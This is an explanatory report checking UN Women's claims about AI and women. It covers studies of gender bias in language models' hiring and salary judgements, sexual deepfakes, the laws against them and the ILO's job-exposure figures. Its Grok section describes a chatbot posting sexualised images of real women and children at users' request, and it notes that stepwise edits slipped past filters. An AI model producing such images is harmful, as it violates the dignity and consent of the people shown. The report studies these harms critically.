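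The gap is smaller when a model judges one applicant at a time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured how often thirteen models approved the same CV under a man's and a woman's name. Only GPT-3.5 favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had the largest gap, and the next largest was 2.12 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, had no measurable gap.

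An average advantage for women can hide a disadvantage for some groups. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports a large randomised experiment on five leading models, which favoured female candidates but marked down Black men with identical qualifications. A test that compared only women with men would not have shown that Black men fared worst.

Some models still favour men. One team used job advertisements from India's national employment portal to test whether six open models, most of them small, would choose a man or an equally qualified woman for an interview. eWeek reported that Ministral chose the woman 1.4 per cent of the time and Gemma 87.3 per cent. Most of the models also tended to recommend women for lower-paid jobs. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) changed the name and gender on more than 14,000 artificial Mexican CVs. Their model scored truck drivers higher when the CV was a man's, and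 nurses and primary school teachers higher when it was a woman's. A tool like that might select equal numbers of women and men overall while still favouring each for jobs traditionally associated with their gender.

### What salary they suggest

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 120 real CVs under different names or pronouns. The models were 14.46 per cent more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they mostly rated her as better qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, and the largest was 11 cents, when Mistral hired for consulting jobs. Asking the models to be fair or to explain their reasons did not reliably reduce the bias.

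*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found bias in the same direction with a more careful design. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, or roughly $750 to $2,700 a year.

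The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, however. A man might be "decisive" where the same woman was "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the CVs and swapped the names and the wording separately. These were the effects on the ordinary recruiter's salary estimate:

| Model | Effect of a man's name, title and pronouns | Effect of masculine wording |
|---|---|---|
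| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% |

In the senior expert role, only Llama still gave a significantly higher figure for the man's name, while the wording mattered for all four models. If real women and men describe themselves in these different ways, hiding applicants' names would therefore remove only part of the gap. Whether they do is uncertain, because the researchers took the descriptions from phrases generated by a language model and did not check them with human readers.

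A model that gives women lower salary estimates than men may simply be predicting what they would be paid, based on the pay data it learned from. Gerszberg and colleagues note that women working full-time in the United States earned 84 cents for every dollar that men earned in 2024. The gap in the model's estimates is smaller. The prediction becomes discrimination when an employer uses it to set an offer, or when a woman uses it to decide how much to ask for. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of three tasks by Sorokovikova and colleagues, which found that gender bias was most pronounced in salary negotiation advice and negligible in answers to benchmark questions.

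### What they write about women and men

Summarising records is an ordinary use of AI, and it can affect what help people get. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, copied the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and swapped the gender in each copy. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, summarised the two versions. Gemma wrote more about physical and mental health problems when the person was a man, used more direct language about men and played down women's needs more often. Llama 3 showed no difference by gender on any measure. Rickman did not follow what social workers did with the summaries, so the study makes harm to women plausible but does not demonstrate it. The Llama 3 result is just as useful to a council choosing software, since it shows that a model of the same age can summarise records without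 this bias.

Models also make assumptions when the user leaves out details. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Nature, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found that women appeared younger than men in the same occupations, both in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and in nine language models. US census data show no systematic age difference. When ChatGPT wrote CVs, it made the women younger and less experienced, and when it rated CVs, it gave older men higher marks. The paired tests above could not have found these assumptions, because they give both candidates the same experience.

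An AI model used to rate another model's answers can miss this kind of stereotype. In *TriEval* (2026), an automated judge found bias in 0.0 per cent of cases across four small models. Yet Llama 3 and Mistral always described male chief executives as confident and decisive, and female ones as empathetic and collaborative. The judge passed these answers because the descriptions were equally positive and professional.

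### Why the direction changes

Much of the disagreement between results comes from the task the models are given. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, so the tests did not differ because they used different models. When the models had to choose between equal candidates, they mostly favoured women. When they wrote freely or had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, they mostly followed the stereotype. On two tests that ask about stereotypes directly, they nearly always gave a neutral answer.

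This is probably because gender is more noticeable in some tasks than in others. Given equally good CVs from John and Amy, a model that has learned to avoid discriminating against women may overcorrect and favour Amy. A request for a story or a summary usually doesn't mention fairness, so the model follows the patterns in its training text. Rozado's results fit this explanation. When the 22 models rated each CV alone, from 1 to 10, the women's advantage was negligible, and no single model had a significant gap. In a parallel test of social class by Guey and colleagues, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, which looks like the same overcorrection.

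This explanation remains a hypothesis. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* offers some support, since the models that leaned most towards women also tended to lean towards Black candidates, as one would expect if the same training had caused both. But Rozado leaves open whether the preference comes from the original text or from later training. To settle this, a developer would have to run these tests on one model before and after each stage of training.

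A general preference for women would not explain all of the models' choices. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, tested 20 models on 24 situations in which they had to choose between a man and a woman. For good outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage, they chose the woman 56.4 per cent of the time. If they simply favoured women, they should have chosen the man about as often for bad outcomes, such as a layoff or an eviction, but they did so 51.3 per cent of the time, which is close to even. The two medical decisions, on urgent treatment and an organ transplant, showed no significant gap either.

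Models that favour women can also follow an old stereotype. In Rozado's CV study, the models favoured women more strongly in occupations where women already hold a larger share of the jobs (a correlation of 0.48). According to the review of earlier research in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, which gender a model favours may also depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

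Models from different companies can also behave differently on the same task. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten models sentences a child might write, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and asked them to imagine the writer. Mistral Small 4 attributed about 39 per cent of the boyish sentences to girls, but only 16 per cent of the girlish ones to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed about 1 per cent of the boyish sentences to girls and 31 per cent of the girlish ones to boys. In a second experiment, models rated how acceptable it was to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5's average rating was 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7 and Llama 4 Scout always answered 1, whoever the victim was. Nobody makes real decisions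 like this, but the gap in GPT-5.5's answers is far larger than any in the hiring tests.

### Has the bias shrunk?

Openly sexist text has become rarer, but *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) argues that discrimination has changed form without declining. The paper compares sentence completions from four generations of OpenAI models in a test much like UNESCO's. It counts completions that one program flagged as sexist but a second program, which looks for toxic language, did not flag. For sentences about women, the rate was 22 per cent for GPT-2, 29 per cent for GPT-3 and 5.5 per cent for GPT-4. It returned to 29 per cent for GPT-5 when the prompts included conversational context.

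Checks by human readers do not support that very well. The readers agreed that 77 per cent of these flagged completions from GPT-2 and 69 per cent from GPT-3 were demeaning or stereotyping, but they agreed with none of the flags for GPT-4 and 8 per cent for GPT-5 without the added context. Many of the later flags were therefore probably false alarms. A count of hurtful words is better evidence for the paper's argument. It flagged 39.7 per cent of GPT-5's completions about women and 32.9 per cent of those about men, whereas in earlier generations the share was slightly higher for men. Both figures are still far below GPT-2's, which were about 66 per cent for women and 70 per cent for men.

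UN Women could still have made a stronger case with newer evidence. Eight of the ten tests that Guey and colleagues ran found gender bias in models from leading developers. The two exceptions were BBQ and BiasAsker, direct tests on which the models have learned the safe answer. Developers have often reported BBQ scores for their own models, but a good score is now little evidence that a model is unbiased. In the experiment with children's sentences, GPT-5.5 followed the stereotype about nine times in ten for both girlish and boyish sentences, so Bolzoni and Capraro found no significant difference between the two. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 and the newest model in any of these tests, did much the same.

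Small effects also matter more when many organisations use the same model. A woman who meets one prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere, but if most employers in her field take salary estimates from the same few models, she may get the same 2 per cent reduction each time. This is hypothetical, since none of these studies observed real employers.

Those who think the problem has shrunk or reversed also have good evidence, particularly on decisions. The preference for women in hiring appears across many models, with both real and artificial CVs, and does not seem to result from simplified prompts. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that adding realistic company details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, and that simple anti-bias instructions did not prevent them. A man who loses an interview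 this way has suffered gender bias as much as a woman would have, but the call does not mention this possibility. The pay gap is the main evidence on the other side, but it is small, and the pay tests used models that were already old by late 2026.

OpenAI's own research also suggests that the problem is small. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to the same request from users with different names. Fewer than 1 per cent of the differences caused by the names reflected a harmful stereotype. However, the study relied largely on another language model to identify stereotypes, and *TriEval* shows how such a model can miss milder ones.

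There is good evidence that open sexism has declined but poor evidence that stereotyped portrayal has, since the newest models still produce the kind of stereotypes found in Llama 2's stories. An overall trend is harder to establish because different tests give different rankings of which models are more biased. When Guey and colleagues ranked the models on each of eight tests, the agreement between rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. They then added six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5. Only two of the six tests they could compare rated this weaker group as more biased than the newer models. Each test had just 12 to 40 questions, so larger tests might produce more consistent rankings. For now, a developer's claim that its latest model is less biased than the last one may hold on one test but not on another.

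## How is AI used to abuse women and girls?

People use AI to make fake sexual images of women and girls, harass them on a large scale, impersonate them and spread false stories about them. Researchers have measured the fake images much better than the other kinds of abuse. UN Women's figures come from a survey of women in public life. UN Women quoted the survey accurately, but the figures do not show how common this abuse is among women in general, and they include some abuse that may not involve AI.

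### The main forms

Much technology-facilitated gender-based violence needs no AI. A man who posts a real intimate photograph of a former partner only needs a phone.

A sexual deepfake either puts a real person's face on somebody else's body or alters an ordinary photograph to make the person appear undressed or in a sexual pose, which is often called "nudification". Some deepfakes simulate rape. In automated harassment, software writes or posts the abuse, so one person can send as many messages as a crowd. Impersonators may use a fake account or a cloned voice. Gendered disinformation attacks a woman with false claims that draw on sexist stereotypes, such as an invented affair between a candidate and her boss. Abusers often combine these forms, for example by using a fake picture as evidence for a false story and automated accounts to spread both. *Bridging the gap* (Schnidrig, 2026) also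 lists surveillance and location tracking, which attackers in some conflicts have used to find women and their families.

### What AI changed

Long before AI, people faked sexual pictures in darkrooms and later with photo-editing software, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. AI made these pictures cheaper, more realistic and far easier to produce.

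In 2019 many deepfake programs still required some programming and a powerful graphics processor, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from the Amsterdam company Deeptrace. People without those skills could pay someone else to make the video. One online service needed 250 photographs of the target and took two days, and prices started at $2.99 a video. That June, an app appeared that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It did not work on men, because its developers had trained it only on images of women. They withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating.

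By 2026, a person could make and publish a sexualised fake of a woman with a single public message. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older process as four steps: find a tool, get pictures of the target, make the fake in private and publish it somewhere else. On the social network X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the site, for a sexualised version. Grok then posted the result in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

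Specialist services have also become easier to find. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found links to 54 commercial nudification apps on a mainstream discussion site whose users tend to have less technical skill. On a forum with more skilled users, it found 156 files for adapting image models to depict particular people, covering 141 female celebrities.

The range of targets seems to have widened too. In Deeptrace's 2019 sample of pornographic deepfakes, 99 per cent of the people shown were entertainers. In Fontana and colleagues' sample from early 2026, private individuals made up 22.7 per cent. The second figure is rough, because an AI model classified people's roles and was right in only 52 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite evidence of fakes spreading in schools and workplaces, where the maker often knows the victim.

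### The survey behind UN Women's figures

UN Women's call includes four figures on online abuse, all from a survey that UN Women commissioned and researchers at City St George's, University of London, oversaw. Almost one in four of the women human rights defenders, activists and journalists surveyed had experienced AI-assisted online violence (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Tipping point*). According to a second report on the survey, 12 per cent had had personal images shared without consent, 6 per cent had been targets of deepfakes or manipulated images, and more than one in four had received unsolicited sexual advances (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Tipping point*).

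The survey ran from 27 August to 13 November 2025 in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. The researchers analysed answers from 874 people, including 641 women from 119 countries. UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and their partners sent the survey to people in their networks, who could pass it on, so the sample was not random. Women who had suffered abuse may well have been keener to answer, and women outside these networks were unlikely to see the survey. Both reports state that the results are "not generalizable".

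The one-in-four figure comes from a survey question about whether, to the best of the respondent's knowledge, any online violence she had experienced had involved AI. Of the 558 women who answered, about 133 (23.8 per cent) said yes. Another 83 skipped the question, and counting them all as "no" would lower the share to 21 per cent. The rate was 30 per cent for writers and other public communicators, 28 per cent for human rights defenders and activists, and 19 per cent for journalists.

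It is unclear what these women experienced. A respondent usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote an abusive message, so the true number could be higher or lower. Six per cent of the women, roughly 40 people, reported "deepfakes or manipulated images/video", so deepfakes can account for only a minority of the cases. That category also includes ordinary photo editing and images that are not sexual. Posetti and colleagues planned to examine AI-assisted abuse in more detail in a later report.

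The 12 per cent figure is even less specific to AI. It covers the sharing of personal images without consent, "including those of a sexual or intimate nature", so it would include a real holiday photograph that a stalker reposted. Unsolicited sexual advances need not involve AI either, although UN Women lists them under the heading that AI is "intensifying violence against women and girls".

The survey can't establish that AI is intensifying the violence, because the published reports give no earlier figure for AI-assisted abuse. The nearest comparison is with a 2020 survey of women journalists, in which 73 per cent said they had experienced online violence in their work. In 2025 the figure was 75 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference, although generative AI had come into wide use between the two surveys. The share of women journalists who linked online abuse to an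 attack or harassment offline did rise, from 20 to 42 per cent, but nothing in the survey connects the rise to AI. The reports also give no results for the 210 men who took part, so they can't show how much worse women fare than men in the same jobs.

The survey is useful evidence about the women who answered it, and the harm they described is severe. Nearly a quarter had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression connected to online violence, and 13 per cent had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. UN Women could fairly say that AI-assisted abuse is already familiar to women activists and journalists in many countries. Estimating how common it is among women in general would require a random sample of the population and questions about specific acts.

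### Are nearly all deepfakes sexual images of women?

Campaigners and politicians often say that 96 or 98 per cent of deepfakes are pornographic and that 99 or 100 per cent of the targets are women. UN Women did not use these numbers in its June call and made only the safer claim that deepfakes disproportionately target women and girls.

The 96 per cent figure comes from Deeptrace's 2019 count. The company, which sold deepfake detection, found 14,678 videos online, almost twice the 7,964 it had found the previous December. Of these, 13,254 were on websites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, together 96 per cent of the total. In IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, Henry Ajder, who led the research, acknowledged that the team had largely skipped the dark web and had hardly looked beyond the English-speaking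 internet. The team also could not reach privately shared videos, and it did not count still images.

Deeptrace examined a smaller set of videos to find out who the targets were. According to Vice, the set contained 7,144 videos from five deepfake pornography sites and fewer than 500 from 14 YouTube channels. Everyone in the pornographic videos was a woman, while 61 per cent of the people in the YouTube videos, which were not pornographic, were men. The claim that "all the targets are women" was therefore true of pornographic deepfakes on those five sites, but not of deepfakes in general.

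FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, traced the 98 and 99 per cent figures to a 2023 report by Security Hero, a company that runs a website about identity fraud. According to Euronews (2023), Security Hero's analysts studied 95,820 videos, 85 online channels and more than 100 websites. They found that 98 per cent of the videos were pornographic and that 99 per cent of the people in the pornography were women. FactCheckNI accepted these figures as supported by evidence, but the evidence it cites is Security Hero's own report.

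Security Hero's widely repeated figure of a 550 per cent rise in the number of videos since 2019 is weaker. The rise from Deeptrace's count of 14,678 to Security Hero's 95,820 is 553 per cent, so Security Hero seems to have compared its own total with another company's. Some of the growth could come from searching more sites. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), an academic study, does confirm that the numbers were large. It reports that one site alone had 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views.

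Later researchers have mostly studied single platforms, so there is no good up-to-date figure for the whole web. The 98 per cent figure is probably too high now, because the analysts in 2019 and 2023 found most of their videos where people collected pornography, whereas by 2026 ordinary users were altering pictures of real people for jokes, politics and fraud. The newest evidence on the targets' gender comes from Grok, where Fontana and colleagues found that 80.9 per cent of the people sexualised without apparent consent looked like women. That is still a large majority, but well below the earlier 99 per cent, perhaps because Grok's users also made sexualised pictures of male politicians to ridicule them.

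### The Grok case

xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature in December 2025. Its use on X exploded on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users were asking it to undress women and children in real photographs.

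Several groups measured what Grok was posting, and their results differ widely because they counted different things:

| Who counted | Dates | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
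| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which Grok made an intimate image of a real person on request | About 3% |

The Times used two AI models to examine 525,000 images, one to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection. Scaling the result up to the total, it estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them were sexualised, which scales up to about three million out of 4.6 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

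CCDH's broad definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so a holiday picture in a bikini could count whether or not anyone had objected to it. The second *Tipping point* report nevertheless describes the three million as "nudified" images, which CCDH did not claim. The lower Times figure has a similar weakness, since software can detect whether a picture looks sexual but not whether the woman agreed to it.

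Most of the people shown probably had not consented. In AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), 95 per cent of the messages to Grok were replies to other people's posts, and 83 per cent of the people making requests appeared to be men. Women made up 81 per cent of those shown in minimal clothing. Even if only a tenth of CCDH's three million images were made without consent, that would be 300,000 in eleven days.

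On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the following week it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. When AI Forensics measured again on 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had dropped from about half to under a tenth. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where the researchers could still generate full nudity and sexual acts. Months later, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, WIRED found more such images among Grok's public creations, and xAI removed the ones it was shown.

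The most careful measurement is from after the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues collected two million Grok conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualising a real person on request, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations analysed. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured, the share is 2.94 per cent. The true share may be higher, because the researchers excluded 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, some perhaps because X had removed them. Even if all of those were abusive, the share would be below 6 per cent.

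The definitions behind the 65 and 3 per cent figures are too different for the two to show how far abuse fell. AI Forensics counted the same thing both times, so its two measurements are better evidence of a fall. They suggest that a company can stop most of this abuse quickly when it chooses to. The remaining cases came steadily throughout the five weeks. Most involved altering a photograph in steps, many of which would look innocent alone, so a filter that checks each request separately can miss them.

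Regulators reacted within days, but formal enforcement has been slow. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. Indonesia blocked Grok, and India ordered X to remove unlawful content and review how it ran the system, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

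Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January and tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at Ofcom's last update, on 14 October. By then, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom had dropped the part about protecting children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued provisional findings on illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block the site.

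### Laws against intimate deepfakes

The United States, the EU and Britain all have laws aimed at this abuse, but they differ in whether they punish making an image or only sharing it. The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report, according to Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. Platforms had a year to prepare, so this duty has applied since May 2026.

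The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires every member state to make it a crime to publish sexually explicit deepfakes without the consent of the person shown, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Governments have until June 2027 to put that into national law, so in late 2026 a victim's protection still depended on the country she lived in. The directive does not cover deepfakes that their makers keep private. It regulates what people do, so a ban on nudification systems themselves would belong in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

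The law in England and Wales goes further by also covering the creation of intimate deepfakes. Sharing one without consent has been a crime since January 2024, and making or requesting one without consent has been a crime since February 2026. The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal intimate images, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering them, and remove them swiftly once they know about them. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop such images and deepfakes from spreading.

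The British law does not cover some chatbots, however. Katten, a law firm, explains that the Act treats an AI image posted on a social network like any other post, but excludes a chatbot that lets users talk only to the chatbot, does not search multiple websites or databases and cannot generate pornography. If somebody used such a chatbot to alter a woman's picture, she could still report that person to the police, but Ofcom would have no power over the chatbot's provider under this Act.

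### Objections on free speech and enforcement

The main free-speech objection to the Take It Down Act concerns its 48-hour removal rule. Platforms risk a penalty for leaving up an illegal image but very little for removing a lawful one, so they will tend to remove anything reported. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people could use false reports to take down journalism, satire or lawful sexual content. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, welcomed the new criminal offence but also thought the removal rule was too easy to misuse. US copyright law has a similar notice system but, unlike the Act, it penalises knowingly false notices and lets the person who posted the material contest its removal.

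Supporters of a removal duty can reply that voluntary reporting had failed. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which researchers reported sexual images to X. Reports that the images were non-consensual led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly. A legal duty evidently changes what a platform does. Supporters can also cite UN Women's survey, in which 41 per cent of women said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence. These are good arguments for a removal duty, but they do not address the complaint about false reports. Congress could do that by adding the safeguards from copyright law.

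A different objection is that the laws don't work. To test this, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three forums around the time the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act and the largest deepfake site closed, which happened a week apart in spring 2025. They used activity in other pornographic sections to predict how active the deepfake sections would have been without these events. Posts and requests for deepfakes exceeded the prediction, and the researchers saw no sign that the forums were removing any. Users of the closed site had probably moved elsewhere. The study shows that passing a law and losing one big site did not deter people, but its data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to obey the 48-hour rule, so it can't show what active enforcement would do.

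Criminal law also depends on the police to enforce it. A quarter of the women in UN Women's survey had reported online violence to the police. Of those, only 10 per cent said their report had led to charges, 27 per cent said police were reluctant or refused to investigate, and 24 per cent felt that officers had blamed them. These figures cover all online violence, and cases where an anonymous person in another country made the deepfake are likely to be harder to pursue.

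Enforcement on a single platform looks more promising, because a small number of people do much of the harm. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 confirmed cases on X. Repeat offenders, of whom there were 170, accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine accounts produced a fifth. X could have prevented many of these cases by suspending users after their first offence, although some would no doubt have returned under new names.

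## What does AI mean for women's work, inside and outside the AI industry?

In its call, UN Women says that outside the AI industry, women are "nearly twice as likely" as men to have a job at high risk of automation, and that inside it they make up only 30 per cent of the workforce. It gave no source for either figure. Both have a basis in published data, but the first describes what AI could do to women's jobs rather than what it has done, and the second dates from 2022.

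### How the ILO scores jobs

The automation claim probably comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, which published an index in May 2025 of how exposed each occupation is to generative AI. The ILO built the index with Poland's National Research Institute, using nearly 30,000 job descriptions, worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025).

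The ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* explains the method. The researchers divided each of the 436 occupations in the standard international classification into tasks. They scored each task from 0, if generative AI cannot do it, to 1, if AI can do all of it. They then calculated the average of each occupation's task scores and their standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary.

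In one invented occupation, four tasks score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, so the average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is only 0.05. AI could do a good part of every task. In a second invented occupation, the four tasks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, not much lower, but the standard deviation is 0.35. AI could take over the first two tasks but do little of the other two, so the employer would still need a person.

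The ILO uses both numbers to sort exposed occupations into four levels, which it calls gradients. In gradient 4, the highest, AI could do most of the tasks and the scores vary little. Occupations in gradients 2 and 3 mix tasks AI can do with tasks it can't. Those in gradient 1 have a low average score but include a few tasks AI could largely take over. All other occupations have minimal exposure or none.

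Finally, the researchers used labour force surveys from more than 140 countries to work out how many women and men have jobs at each level of exposure. Every occupation has one set of scores, so a male secretary is as exposed as a female one. Any gap between women and men in the results therefore comes entirely from the occupations they work in.

The ILO index's scores rely heavily on Polish data, which may be a weak basis for global figures, but the index agrees fairly well with two others based on American data about which jobs are most exposed. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of caste and AI in India, compared the three across 130 groups of occupations and found that the ILO's ranking had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.83 with the other two. All three could still be wrong about what will happen to those jobs.

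### Is "nearly twice as likely" accurate?

Gradient 4 jobs make up 4.7 per cent of women's employment worldwide and 2.4 per cent of men's. The women's share is 1.96 times the men's, which fits UN Women's wording. UN Women's *Gender Snapshot 2025*, a review of progress towards the UN's development goals, has almost the same figures, according to Feminism in India's *New UN Report Finds That Women's Jobs Face Greater Threats* (2025).

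Other ways of counting give very different ratios. The gap between women and men is smaller if the count includes jobs with any level of exposure, and larger in high-income countries. The Fortune article *AI in the workplace is nearly 3 times more likely to take* (Rogelberg, 2025) used the figures for high-income countries. A March 2026 ILO brief counted occupations instead of workers, comparing female-majority occupations with male-majority ones.

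| What the source counts | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with any exposure, worldwide (*Gender Snapshot*) | 27.6% | 21.1% | 1.3 |
| Jobs with the highest exposure, worldwide (*Gender Snapshot*) | 4.6% | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| Jobs with the highest exposure, worldwide (ILO, 2025) | 4.7% | 2.4% | 2.0 |
| Jobs with the highest exposure, high-income countries (ILO, 2025) | 9.6% | 3.5% | 2.7 |
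| Female- and male-dominated occupations with any exposure (ILO, 2026) | 29% | 16% | 1.8 |
| Female- and male-dominated occupations at high risk of automation (ILO, 2026) | 16% | 3% | 5.3 |

UN Women may have taken its figure from the 2026 brief. The ILO's announcement of the brief has a line about generative AI driving job growth in technology-intensive sectors, and UN Women's call has nearly the same line, followed by the same 30 per cent figure for women's share of the AI workforce. If UN Women did use the brief, it turned a statement about occupations into one about women. These statements differ because a count of occupations gives the same weight to an occupation with ten thousand workers as to one with ten million. The claim is still correct as worded because the 2025 index supports it.

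The ratio does not show how small the group is. Fewer than 5 per cent of employed women worldwide work in the most exposed occupations, and the difference between women and men is 2.3 percentage points. The share of women is about twice as high in high-income countries, at nearly one in ten.

The pattern also varies by region. In Europe and North America, 40.2 per cent of women's jobs have some exposure, as Feminism in India reports from the *Gender Snapshot*. In Central and Southern Asia, 9.0 per cent of women's jobs are exposed, compared with 20.6 per cent of men's. In sub-Saharan Africa, women are more exposed than men overall but slightly less likely to be in the highest category (0.6 per cent against 0.8). *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compared 138 countries and found women more exposed than men in most of them. The biggest exceptions were countries where many women work in farming.

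UN Women's claim that the disruption "will fall hardest on women" therefore fits office workers in London or Manila much better than farm workers in India. But women in poorer countries are not necessarily safe. The ILO warned in 2025 that even a little automation could do a lot of damage where labour protections are weak.

The ILO's 2025 index put 34 per cent of jobs in high-income countries in exposed occupations. The ILO's announcement of its 2026 brief gave the share as 41 per cent without explaining the increase, while the figure for low-income countries stayed at 11 per cent. The 41 per cent may be the share for women alone, since it is close to the *Gender Snapshot* figure for women in Europe and North America.

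### Why clerical work drives the gap

Women hold most of the world's jobs as secretaries, receptionists, payroll clerks and accounting assistants. These jobs involve a lot of data entry, document formatting and scheduling, which AI already does well. Men more often work in construction, manufacturing and manual trades, where a system that produces text is of little use. Women's jobs are more exposed to AI mostly because of this old division of work, and the gap would shrink if more men took office jobs, even if AI did not change.

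According to the *Gender Snapshot*, as reported by Firstpost, those most affected are young, urban women with a medium or high level of education, not the poorest women. Those in banking, finance, insurance and the public sector are particularly affected. Saadia Zahidi of the World Economic Forum, which publishes a yearly report on gender gaps, said in September 2026 that white-collar work had given many women "very good livelihoods" over the past few decades and that AI was disrupting those roles, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI risks wider gender inequality in jobs market* (2026).

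### Exposure is not job loss

The ILO describes its figures on AI and jobs as potential exposure and as an upper limit. Employment effects would reach that limit only if employers everywhere fully adopted the technology, and many will not do so soon because they lack reliable electricity, broadband, skilled staff or money. Press reports, however, often treat exposed jobs as jobs that AI will eliminate. Rogelberg's headline described AI as nearly three times more likely to "take" a woman's job than a man's, and Feminism in India wrote that 27.6 per cent of women's jobs faced potential displacement, but the ILO found neither of these things.

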